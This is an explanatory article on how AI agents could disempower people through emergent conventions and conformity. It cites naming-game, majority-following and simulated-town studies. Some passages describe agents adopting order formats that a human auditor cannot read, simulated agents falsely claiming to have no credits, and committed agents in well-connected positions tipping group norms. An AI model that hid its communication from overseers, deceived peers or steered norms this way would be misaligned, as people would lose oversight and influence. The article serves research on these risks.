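# How AI agents could displace people through shared norms, without hostile intent

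## What norms among AI agents are, and how they can harm bystanders

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly carry out tasks for people by using software, sending messages and spending money. Some of those messages now go to other AI systems. Systems that deal with one another repeatedly can settle into shared practices, as people do, and those practices can leave people worse off, or with less say over what happens, even if no system aims to harm anyone. The long-run worry is disempowerment, meaning that people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. This differs from the better-known worry that an AI system will set out to take control. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the philosophy of social conventions, which goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century.

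### AI agents and how much they do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting. A chatbot might list three flights to Lisbon, while an agent can do a travel agent's job by comparing the flights, paying for one and entering it in the calendar. The most common agents in software are coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes tools of this kind as able to take a multi-step task from a user, then inspect files, run commands and change documents on their own. The line between chatbots and agents is blurry, because chatbots also use tools. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns (a request and the work that follows it) and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool.

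The amount of work agents do in late 2026 varies widely. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June, yet Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the company's active individual users had used it in the previous four weeks, against 17.3% of users on business accounts and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Both companies sell agents and use them far more than most firms do. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Agents are still scarce on the open web. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors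 Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) put them at 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, and Packer, who sells agent detection, had little reason to understate the figure. Work that passes between agents is harder to measure. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, and *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that coding agents generally hand work to more sub-agents as tasks get harder. SoluTerminal, a firm that builds software with many agents, reports in *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (2026) that in the first week of November, 57% of its Claude usage, weighted by cost, went on turns started by another agent's message, and about 20% on turns started by a person. One week at one firm doesn't represent the economy, but it shows that work between agents can already exceed the work people ask for directly.

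### Conventions

Hume's example of a convention was two men in a rowing boat, who must row in time to move and do so without any agreement. The philosopher David Lewis gave an exact account of this idea in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view. Lewis begins with a coordination problem, in which people want their actions to fit together and more than one way of fitting them would work. For example, some groups greet by shaking hands, some by bowing, and some with a kiss on the cheek, and each person wants to do what the other does.

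A convention is a regularity that solves such a problem when it keeps coming up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, Lewis counts a regularity in a population's behaviour as a convention when five things hold:

1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Everyone wants full conformity, provided that at most one member is out of step.
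5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, to which everyone would want full conformity on the same proviso.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. Drivers in the United States keep right because other drivers do, and keeping left would work just as well if everyone did it.

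Software agents currently face a coordination problem of this sort. An agent that visits a website needs to find out what the site offers to agents. Several competing proposals, some of them before the Internet Engineering Task Force (which sets technical standards for the internet), specify where sites should publish that information. A site could put it in a file at an agreed address, or in the records that link its name to its servers. Either place would work if all websites and agents used the same one. Davis (2026), in *Measuring the Agentic Web, Part 1*, found that only about one in 750 of the million most popular sites publishes any such information.

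Lewis had in mind people who reason about one another, and it is not obvious that software does. Some of his critics have already loosened the account for human cases. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge still counts their language as a convention, because it arose by historical accident and they could have learned another one with similar effort. On his view, people can follow a convention without knowing that it is arbitrary. His version applies to AI agents more easily than Lewis's.

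### Norms, institutions and decision procedures

Nobody gains by driving on the wrong side of the road, but people can gain by breaking many other shared rules. Suppose two academics swap houses every summer. Each wants to come home to a tidy house but would find it easier to leave the other's in a mess, so following a rule of tidiness takes effort. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri places social norms in situations like this, where interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation.

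In her account, a rule is a norm in a group when enough members know of it and prefer to follow it provided that enough others follow it and enough others think they should. Some people also need the prospect of a penalty, which for an informal norm can range from gossip to ostracism. In short, a norm is a rule that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and, often, to penalise breaches. Suppose several coding agents share a machine, and each would finish sooner by taking all the processing capacity. If each asks the others first because they do the same, and because they refuse requests from any agent that does not, the agents have a norm. SoluTerminal had its agents ask one another for capacity, then replaced the practice with a lock, which gives capacity to one agent at a time, so access no longer depends on what the agents expect of each other.

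Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, so words like "expect" and "prefer" can describe a program without any assumption about its inner life. Saying that a man prefers to be honest if others are honest is a claim about what he would do if he discovered that they lie, though he may never have thought about it. Researchers can test an AI agent the same way, by changing what the other agents do and watching whether its behaviour changes too.

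Conventions and norms overlap. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people who depend on a convention come to expect conformity and reproach anyone who breaks it. Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, since a group could keep a convention without ever enforcing it. The dispute matters little to the question of how people might lose influence, and "shared norms", used loosely, covers both.

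An institution is a lasting system of norms and roles that organises many agents, such as a market, a company or a court. A court has written rules of procedure and many unwritten habits that judges and lawyers share. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) stresses that informal norms like these often develop without a designer. He gives the example of MoltJournal, a scientific journal that AI research agents use through a programming interface. At human journals, researchers review one another's papers partly out of professional duty, and the work of writing a paper limits submissions. Agents have no established duty to review and can produce papers very quickly. Törnberg therefore suggests a formal rule for such journals, under which the people who run the agents earn credits by supplying adequate reviews and spend credits to submit papers.

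A decision procedure is how an agent turns what it knows into a choice. Bicchieri describes two kinds. A shopper can compare every brand of coffee by price and quality, or just buy the usual one. A purchasing agent can score each offer, with 70% of the weight on price and 30% on delivery time, or follow a stored rule to reorder from the last supplier. Individual shoppers' quirks tend to cancel out among thousands of people, but those of AI agents may not, because, as Törnberg points out, agents that look separate may share an underlying model and its systematic errors.

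### A game with a bystander

A small game shows how a convention can suit everyone who takes part in it and still do damage. Two companies each use an AI agent to buy supplies, and the agents place joint orders. Each agent chooses either a machine-only format, which packs an order into codes that no person can read, or a human-readable format, which spells the order out but takes longer to process. If the formats differ, no order goes through. A human auditor checks the orders for fraud but has no choice to make in the game. The auditor gains 4 if the format is readable and nothing otherwise. The numbers are invented and can be read as thousands of dollars a month.

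| Formats chosen | First agent | Second agent | Auditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both machine-only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Both human-readable | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both agents use the same format, neither has a reason to switch alone. An agent that did would drop from 3 to 0 if they were using the machine-only format, or from 2 to 0 if they were using the readable one. Each match is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, which means that any player who departs from it alone ends up worse off. Either match could be a convention in Lewis's sense.

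The agents prefer to match on machine-only, which gives each of them 3 instead of 2. They are also likely to do so without discussing it. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will choose machine-only with probability *p*. On average, it then gets 3*p* from choosing machine-only and 2(1 − *p*) from choosing readable, so machine-only is better for it whenever *p* is above 2/5. An agent with no idea what its partner will do puts *p* at 1/2 and therefore chooses machine-only.

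When both agents switch from the readable format to the machine-only one, their joint earnings rise from 4 to 6, but the auditor's gain falls from 4 to 0, so the total falls from 8 to 6. Nobody intended the auditor's loss, because neither agent considers the auditor's gain. Lewis's five conditions don't include it either, because they concern the preferences of the population that has the convention, and the auditor is outside that population. Economists call such a loss a negative externality, a harm that an activity does to others without compensating them. It can occur even when the total rises. If readability were worth only 1 to the auditor, the switch would raise the total from 5 to 6, and the auditor would still lose.

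In principle, the auditor could solve the problem by paying each agent 1.5 to use the readable format. Each agent would then get 3.5 and the auditor 1, so all three would do better than under the machine-only convention. But the agents have to switch together. A fine on machine-only messages has the same problem. Any fine above 1 makes it more profitable for both agents to use the readable format than for both to use the machine-only one, but an agent that expects its partner not to switch will pay any fine below 3 rather than switch alone.

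The sociologist James Coleman thought that externalities give rise to norms because people penalise harmful activities in order to regulate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) challenges such explanations by pointing to the many norms that persist despite being harmful or inefficient. Corruption, for example, can bring a society to the brink of collapse without anyone managing to end it. In the game, too, the auditor has the best reason to penalise the machine-only format but cannot read the messages.

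### Hostility, indifference and good will

Hostile intent is the aim of harming people or taking power from them, either for its own sake or as a means to another goal. An agent would have hostile intent if it chose the machine-only format to keep the auditor from understanding it. The agents in the game have no such aim and are indifferent to the auditor, meaning they give the auditor's gain zero weight in their choices.

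Benevolence can help agents avoid a harmful convention at the outset, but on its own it does not undo one that already exists. If each agent counts everyone's gains as its own and tries to maximise the total, both prefer the readable match, which has a total of 8. Before a convention forms, such an agent chooses the machine-only option only if it puts the chance of its partner doing so above 4/7. Once the machine-only convention is in place, however, an agent that switches alone reduces the total from 6 to 0, so even a fully benevolent agent keeps following the convention.

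Real agents are likely to have narrower good will. Much work on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its user or developer wants. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfect alignment with the organisation that runs a system can lead to bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions. For instance, they expect trading bots to obey the letter of financial regulation but violate its spirit. Similarly, a purchasing agent that picks the fastest format for its company serves its user faithfully but disadvantages the auditor.

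The norm-based path to disempowerment covers agents that are indifferent to people or mean them well, but whose combined behavior harms them. It excludes hostile agents. An agent may also care nothing about people either way and still seize power because power is useful for its task, as in the usual argument for AI takeover. Such an agent takes power from people as a means, so it has hostile intent as defined here and belongs with takeover. The distinction may be hard to draw in practice. If an agent began using the machine-only format because it was fast, then kept using it because audits had stopped, its intent would have become hostile while its messages stayed the same.

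## Language models that settle on shared names

Researchers use the naming game, in which players interact only in pairs, to study how conventions form. In the classic version, the players are very simple programs. A simulation picks two at random, and one produces a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the other program also has that name, both delete all other names from their lists. If not, the other program adds the name to its list. After enough pairings, every program has the same single name. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran the game with people, who also arrived at a shared name when any player could be paired with any other.

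In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the simple programs with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents.

### How the game works

A standard run has 24 agents, all copies of one model, and goes like this:

1. The simulation draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the same ten letters, shuffled anew, and picks one without seeing the other's pick.
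3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both picks and the points. It holds only that agent's last five games.
5. The simulation draws the next pair.

The instructions describe a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the agent has to say what Player 1 should pick to score the most points. They don't mention a group or hint that Player 2 is a different agent each time, and nothing rewards agreement beyond the pair. The agents therefore lack the common knowledge that Lewis required of a convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues use "convention" more loosely, for an arbitrary pattern that a whole group shares.

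A game with four agents and two letters, Q and M, shows how agreement can come about. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how often Meta's Llama 3.1 picks each letter after the histories it is most likely to have in its first three games. In the table, the opening picks are an even split, and from then on each agent makes its likeliest pick. (For simplicity, everyone plays once per round.)

| Round | Pairs | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Points each |
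|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | Q | M | Q | M | −50 |
| 2 | 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | M | Q | M | Q | −50 |
| 3 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | M | M | M | M | +100 |

After one mismatch, the model switches to its partner's letter at least 95% of the time, so in round 2 all four agents switch and fail again. If they always did this, the group would never agree, because each mismatch would only make two agents trade letters. After two failures, however, the model favours M. Agents 2 and 4, which have just failed with Q, switch to M 85% of the time, and agents 1 and 3, which have just failed with M, stay with it 55% of the time. The chance that all four now pick M is about 22%, compared with about 0.5% for Q. Once two agents match, each nearly always repeats the letter that worked.

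Full-sized groups reached agreement with all four models in the study. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had settled on a shared letter by population round 15, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. In the team's later papers, a population round has as many pairings as there are agents. If this study counted rounds the same way, each agent had played about 30 games by then. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds as smaller groups.

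### A preference that no single agent shows

If the letters were interchangeable for the models, groups would settle on each about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with Q and M. They asked single agents with empty memories to pick a letter thousands of times, then let 40 groups of each model play until they agreed. The last two columns of the table come from another experiment, on overturning a convention.

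| Model | Single agents picking M | Groups settling on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the models had a statistically detectable preference on its own, yet every Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 group settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. It was weaker in other cases. Claude's runs split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won only 24 of 40 runs.

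A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), makes the case much stronger. It tests four models on eleven pairs of socially loaded words, with 1,000 runs per combination. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". Single agents of all four models start from nearly the same position on "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen's QwQ and Microsoft's Phi-4 settle on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settle on "his".

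A developer who tests for bias by putting a question to one agent with an empty memory would miss this bias, because it appears only in the model's responses to particular histories, which the group produces. A slightly longer test can also mislead. Across the most likely histories, Llama 3.1 picks M 51% of the time in its first game, 49% in its second and 56% in its third, so a tester who stopped after two games might expect the group to settle on Q.

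Tests of individual models can still predict some group behaviour. Flint and colleagues recorded a model's choice probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories of up to five games with two words. Simulations built from those records closely matched groups of actual models. But the tester has to cover the histories that the group will create, and nobody can list every possible history for an agent that has handled a week of emails and purchases.

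The tester also needs to know how many agents there will be and which of them will meet. Flint and colleagues found that as a group grows, it settles on one particular word more and more often, until it chooses that word every time that it agrees at all. The group size at which this happens ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same records to simulate up to 100,000 agents on networks. Large groups of GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but groups of 100,000 always chose "he" when each agent had only four fixed partners. Such reversals are rare. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

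Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, doubt that the outcome in very large groups counts as a norm. Their definition requires that similar groups be able to end up with different rules, and above the threshold they no longer do. If that holds outside the laboratory, the quirks of a few widely used models would decide many shared practices, and which agents happened to interact would matter less.

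### How many agents it takes to change a name

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by starting groups in full agreement on one letter and adding agents that always play the other. If there are too few of these committed agents, the group ends up in a mixed state. Once they reach a critical mass, everyone else switches to their letter. For comparison, the researchers cite a critical mass of 25% from an experiment with people.

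The share of agents needed to change a group's choice was below that figure for some models and above it for others. One agent in 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 group from Q to M. Moving a Llama 2 group from M to Q took 16 of 24, a majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any agents pushing them to. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 test used larger groups, shorter memories and only three runs, compared with ten for the others.

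The position of committed agents in a network can matter more than their number. In their most uneven network, Passaro and colleagues found a median critical mass of 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when the simulation placed them at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. A purchasing agent for a busy marketplace would be well connected. Attackers could exploit such positions, and so could people trying to remove a harmful convention, though removing the convention would be harder where it has a higher payoff than its rival, as in the game with the auditor.

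### Do the models simply know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that LLMs' training data describes such experiments, so the models may just be reproducing the known result. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the original code makes agents drop other names after a match, which makes agreement more likely in later games.

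Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked believed it was facing a single opponent. An agent with that belief should stick to the first letter that works. If all agents did so, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. A memorised script would also fail to explain why a few committed agents can overturn a convention, or why groups of different models favour different names.

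The reply is persuasive on these points, and the four-agent example supports it. The textbook strategy of repeating a success and switching after a failure only makes agents trade letters, so agreement must come from the models departing from it. The complaint about the code matters less now, because agents in the follow-up keep a plain record of their last five games and still converge. In any case, leakage is a bigger problem for researchers who use LLMs as stand-ins for people than for anyone trying to predict AI agents, since deployed agents are trained on the same texts.

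The age of the models is a separate limitation. Even the network study of October 2026 relies on models from 2025 or earlier.

### Stakes, costs and people

The experimenters gave the agents a score and told them to maximise it. Anagnou and Salge point out that this shows LLMs can sustain a convention when given a reason to, but not which conventions they would form by themselves. A purchasing agent might be instructed to "get a good deal" while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. With no score attached to either aim, its choices depend on how the model weighs the two.

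An agent also gives up nothing by picking Q instead of M, whereas following many norms requires a sacrifice. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents could give resources to one another. The higher-scoring half survived each game, and new agents read the survivors' advice before choosing a strategy. Over ten generations, giving increased among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. Agreement on a name is therefore weak evidence that the same agents would follow a norm that required sacrifice.

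The naming game also has no people in it, and two studies suggest that adding them changes the result. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people and pairs of AI systems developed shared ways of describing things, but mixed pairs did not, even when the AI was instructed to write like a person. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied larger mixed groups. Over 40 rounds, random partners each described the same abstract shape, then saw the other's description and a similarity score. With 12.5% agents, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups. With a third agents, they were 23% less alike. With 75% agents, agreement was strong again, but it followed the agents' descriptions.

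People in that last condition moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved towards theirs. Groups led by people had used words like "rabbit" and "sit", and about 80% of their expressions compared the shape to something familiar. In groups with 75% agents, only 5% of expressions did, and words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" took over. Chen and colleagues trace this to the agents' similar starting points and their resistance to change, neither of which involves any wish to lead. The effect depends on the model. In groups where a third of the members were agents, using a smaller model largely removed the disruption. The change in wording did people no harm, but of all these experiments this one comes closest to showing people lose influence over a shared practice.

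### Simulated societies

Other researchers have given agents far more to do than pick a name. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town, built by their company, Emergence AI, where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents have more than 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, voting and paying each other. They can also punch, steal and burn down buildings, although the town's constitution forbids it. Agents that run out of energy die. A proposal that wins 70% of the vote takes effect.

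The developers ran one town for each of four models and a fifth town with a mix of models. All ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents survived without committing a crime, and they added 32 articles to the constitution. The Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, but kept attacking each other and burning property. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes and all died. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents all died within four days, after 183 crimes according to Fortune (2026). Three agents survived in the mixed town.

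These towns come closer than the naming game to institutions that agents run for themselves. It is less clear how far the institutions guided behaviour. Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them. In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour, which counts as rubber-stamping on the developers' own scale. That town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed that it had some.

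The mixed town bears most directly on shared norms. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when living among themselves but only 0.4% in the mixed town, while the rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the rate for the all-Grok town comes from the four days before everyone there died. Agents running the same model in the same town also differed widely, with the mixed town's three Gemini agents breaking rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions. The developers call the other residents a "low-violation majority" when explaining Grok's improvement but a "high-violation majority" when discussing Claude's restraint. Crime in the mixed town levelled off after a rapid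 rise. The developers suggest this could reflect growing restraint, but the deaths of seven of the ten residents might have had the same effect.

The published figures come from one run per town. Repeated runs had the same broad outcomes but different numbers, and the developers present their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. They also chose cheaper models over each company's best. A better test of whether norms influenced the agents' behaviour would be to remove their means of rewarding or penalising one another and see whether the behaviour persists. Anagnou and Salge propose doing this by replaying the logs of multi-agent systems with those means removed, and Emergence AI has released the logs of its five towns.

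## Aligned agents that conform to a harmful majority

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching their partners. Many language models also follow the majority without being rewarded for it. Unlike agreeing on a name, this can lead a group to settle on an answer that most of its members would reject if they chose alone. Two studies led by Giordano De Marzo, a physicist at the University of Konstanz, measured how strongly agents follow one another and worked out when a group can get stuck on such an answer.

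### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave groups of agents a choice with no right answer. Science Advances published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. All agents in a group ran on the same model, and half started with the opinion "k" and half with "z". The simulation repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their opinions, but not its own current opinion, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt called the others "your friends" but didn't tell the agent to agree with them. Agents had no memory, and each chose about ten times on average.

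With 50 agents, groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every run, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent's choice depends on the split it sees. Let *m* be the group's lean, which is the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is an even split. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is then close to

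*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. The number *β* is the majority force. An agent with a majority force of 0 picks either side with equal probability, and one with a very high value nearly always joins the majority. Nine of the ten models fitted this curve. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go against small majorities.

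The formula comes from the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others. Heat disturbs the alignment, so a high majority force corresponds to a low temperature. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicists have represented yes-or-no opinions this way for decades. The analogy lets researchers reuse known results about magnets, but it doesn't explain why a language model follows the majority. Skill at counting doesn't explain it either, because GPT-3.5 Turbo found the most frequent letter in a list about 95% of the time when asked to, yet didn't adopt that letter as its opinion.

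One borrowed result is that a group can develop a lasting lean only if the majority force, *β*, is above 1. Suppose a group starts with a slight lean of 0.10. If *β* is 0.8, agents that choose again have an average lean of tanh(0.08), or about 0.08, so the group's lean fades. If *β* is 2, their average lean is tanh(0.2), or about 0.20, so the group's lean keeps growing.

Full agreement takes a stronger majority force, because an agent sometimes picks the other opinion even when all the others agree. At *β* = 2, this happens 1.8% of the time, which is on average less than one agent in a group of 50 but 18 in a group of 1,000. As a rule, *β* has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

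For most of the models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes practically unreachable beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o, and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the University of Konstanz, compares these figures with the 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is loose because each agent receives a complete and current list of everyone's choices, and a person with such a list could also join the larger side in a group of any size. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, adds that people coordinate through relationships,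 language and institutions, none of which the agents had.

The limits are also out of date. The models in the study date from 2023 to June 2024. When the team later tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500, the majority force held steady or rose slightly with group size, so the limits may have been a weakness of older models.

### When a group can get stuck

Models have no strong views about "k" and "z", but they have leanings on many other questions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political or social, such as "universal healthcare" against "private healthcare", and a few were trivial, such as "cats" against "dogs". The nine models were Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of Google's Gemma 3, four of Alibaba's Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.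 All answered with little or no reasoning.

The formula now needs a second number, the bias *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

A positive bias pushes an agent toward the first opinion as much as an equal shift in the group's lean would. When most of the group holds the second opinion, the bias opposes the majority's influence.

De Marzo and colleagues placed every combination of model and question on a map, with the majority force on one axis and the size of the bias on the other. A curve divides the map in two. On one side, the bias is strong enough that a group always returns to the opinion it favours, whatever its starting point. On the other, the group has two stable states, and where it ends up depends on where it began. Two states are possible when *β* is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

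√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit is about 0.27 for a majority force of 2 and 0.43 for a majority force of 3, so a stronger majority force can trap a group despite a stronger bias.

The two-state region contained more than 60% of the questions for the larger Gemma model, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the map, the team started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavours. Groups in the two-state region tended to stay there, while the others returned to the side the model favours.

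Gemma groups always came to support "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", even when the starting split strongly favoured fossil fuels. They also chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. But when 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every run ended with the group supporting it. Llama 3.1 8B groups did not stay with the starting majority on that question.

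In the two-state region, a group can also stay in the disfavoured state after the minority that tipped it has gone. The remaining agents see only one another's current opinions, which are enough to keep the majority in place. Outside that region, groups recover. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) likewise found that average group behaviour returned towards its original level once the pressure ended.

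De Marzo and colleagues call a group's state "misaligned" if the group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split, whether or not that is harmful. A group that prefers dogs can count as misaligned, and so can one that settles on a harmless answer when its model leans towards a harmful one. Flint and colleagues use a similar term for the naming game, but they say it does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. De Marzo and colleagues' result shows that a group can hold a position its members lean against, but whether that position is harmful depends on the question.

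### A worked example

The following illustration uses the formula with invented values, a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.15. Suppose agents have to decide whether to keep records that people can read, and "yes" is the acceptable answer. The chance that an agent says yes is

½ [1 + tanh(2*m* + 0.3)]

where *m* is 1 if all the others say yes and −1 if they all say no. At *m* = 0, tanh(0.3) is 0.29, so the agent says yes about 65% of the time. This stands in for an agent on its own, although strictly it describes one that sees an even split.

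If everyone else says no, tanh(−1.7) is −0.94, and an agent's chance of saying yes drops to 3%. Once 3% of the group says yes, that chance rises to 4%, and it levels off just below 5%. About 95% of the group therefore keeps saying no, even though each agent would say yes most of the time on its own.

The table follows four groups with different starting points. For simplicity, all agents choose at the same time, and the groups are large enough for random variation to average out.

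| Saying yes at the start | After one round | After two | After three | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| 40% | 45% | 55% | 73% | 99% |
| 30% | 27% | 22% | 17% | 5% |
| 0% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 5% |

If more than about 34% of a group's agents start with the acceptable answer, the group ends up almost unanimous for it, compared with the 65% who would choose it separately. Conformity can therefore improve a group's choices as well as worsen them. In a small group, a harmful majority lasts a long time but not permanently, because a run of chance choices can eventually push the share of acceptable answers above the threshold.

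A harmful norm can already be in place without an attacker having put it there. New agents could join a market where an older generation of agents, or the people before them, had stopped keeping readable records. Each new agent would lean towards keeping readable records but would usually go along with the others.

Training can remove the bad state by strengthening the bias, but a stronger majority force requires a stronger bias. In this example, the bad state disappears once an agent facing an even split says yes more than about 74% of the time. With a majority force of 3, that threshold rises to 93%, so an agent could give the right answer nine times in ten when tested alone and still belong to a group that gets stuck in the bad state. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to have a stronger majority force than smaller ones in the same family, though the difference was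 pronounced in only one of three families.

### Whether current models still conform

The models in both studies are now well behind the best available. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times, which showed the words it used by itself. It then chose between words from a short list, both with and without being told that the other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

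All six models conformed, but only towards answers close to their own. When ten others supposedly chose a word that a model sometimes used itself, the model picked that word 49 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 30 points for a near-synonym it had never used, and there was no increase for a word that gave the sentence a largely different meaning. The effect also varied widely between models. For words they already used, the increase was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

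This pattern fits the map, because a strong enough bias outweighs any majority. It also suggests that a majority will rarely persuade current models to do something they clearly reject, and that close calls are a bigger concern. Many of the practices that could shut people out are close calls, such as how much detail to log or when to ask a person for approval. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps might move a model further than one large step, but they did not test this. The ten sentences were also vocabulary exercises, where another participant's choice can be a sensible hint.

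Some models can also conform to the majority when the right answer is clear. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study by De Marzo's team, in which models compared the lengths of lines. They made no mistakes alone but began to give wrong answers after hearing that a group had done so. They conformed more often when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". Agents may therefore conform less when they know their peers are AI systems, but the agents in the study of 100 opinion pairs still followed the majority when told the others were AI agents.

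### From opinions to conduct

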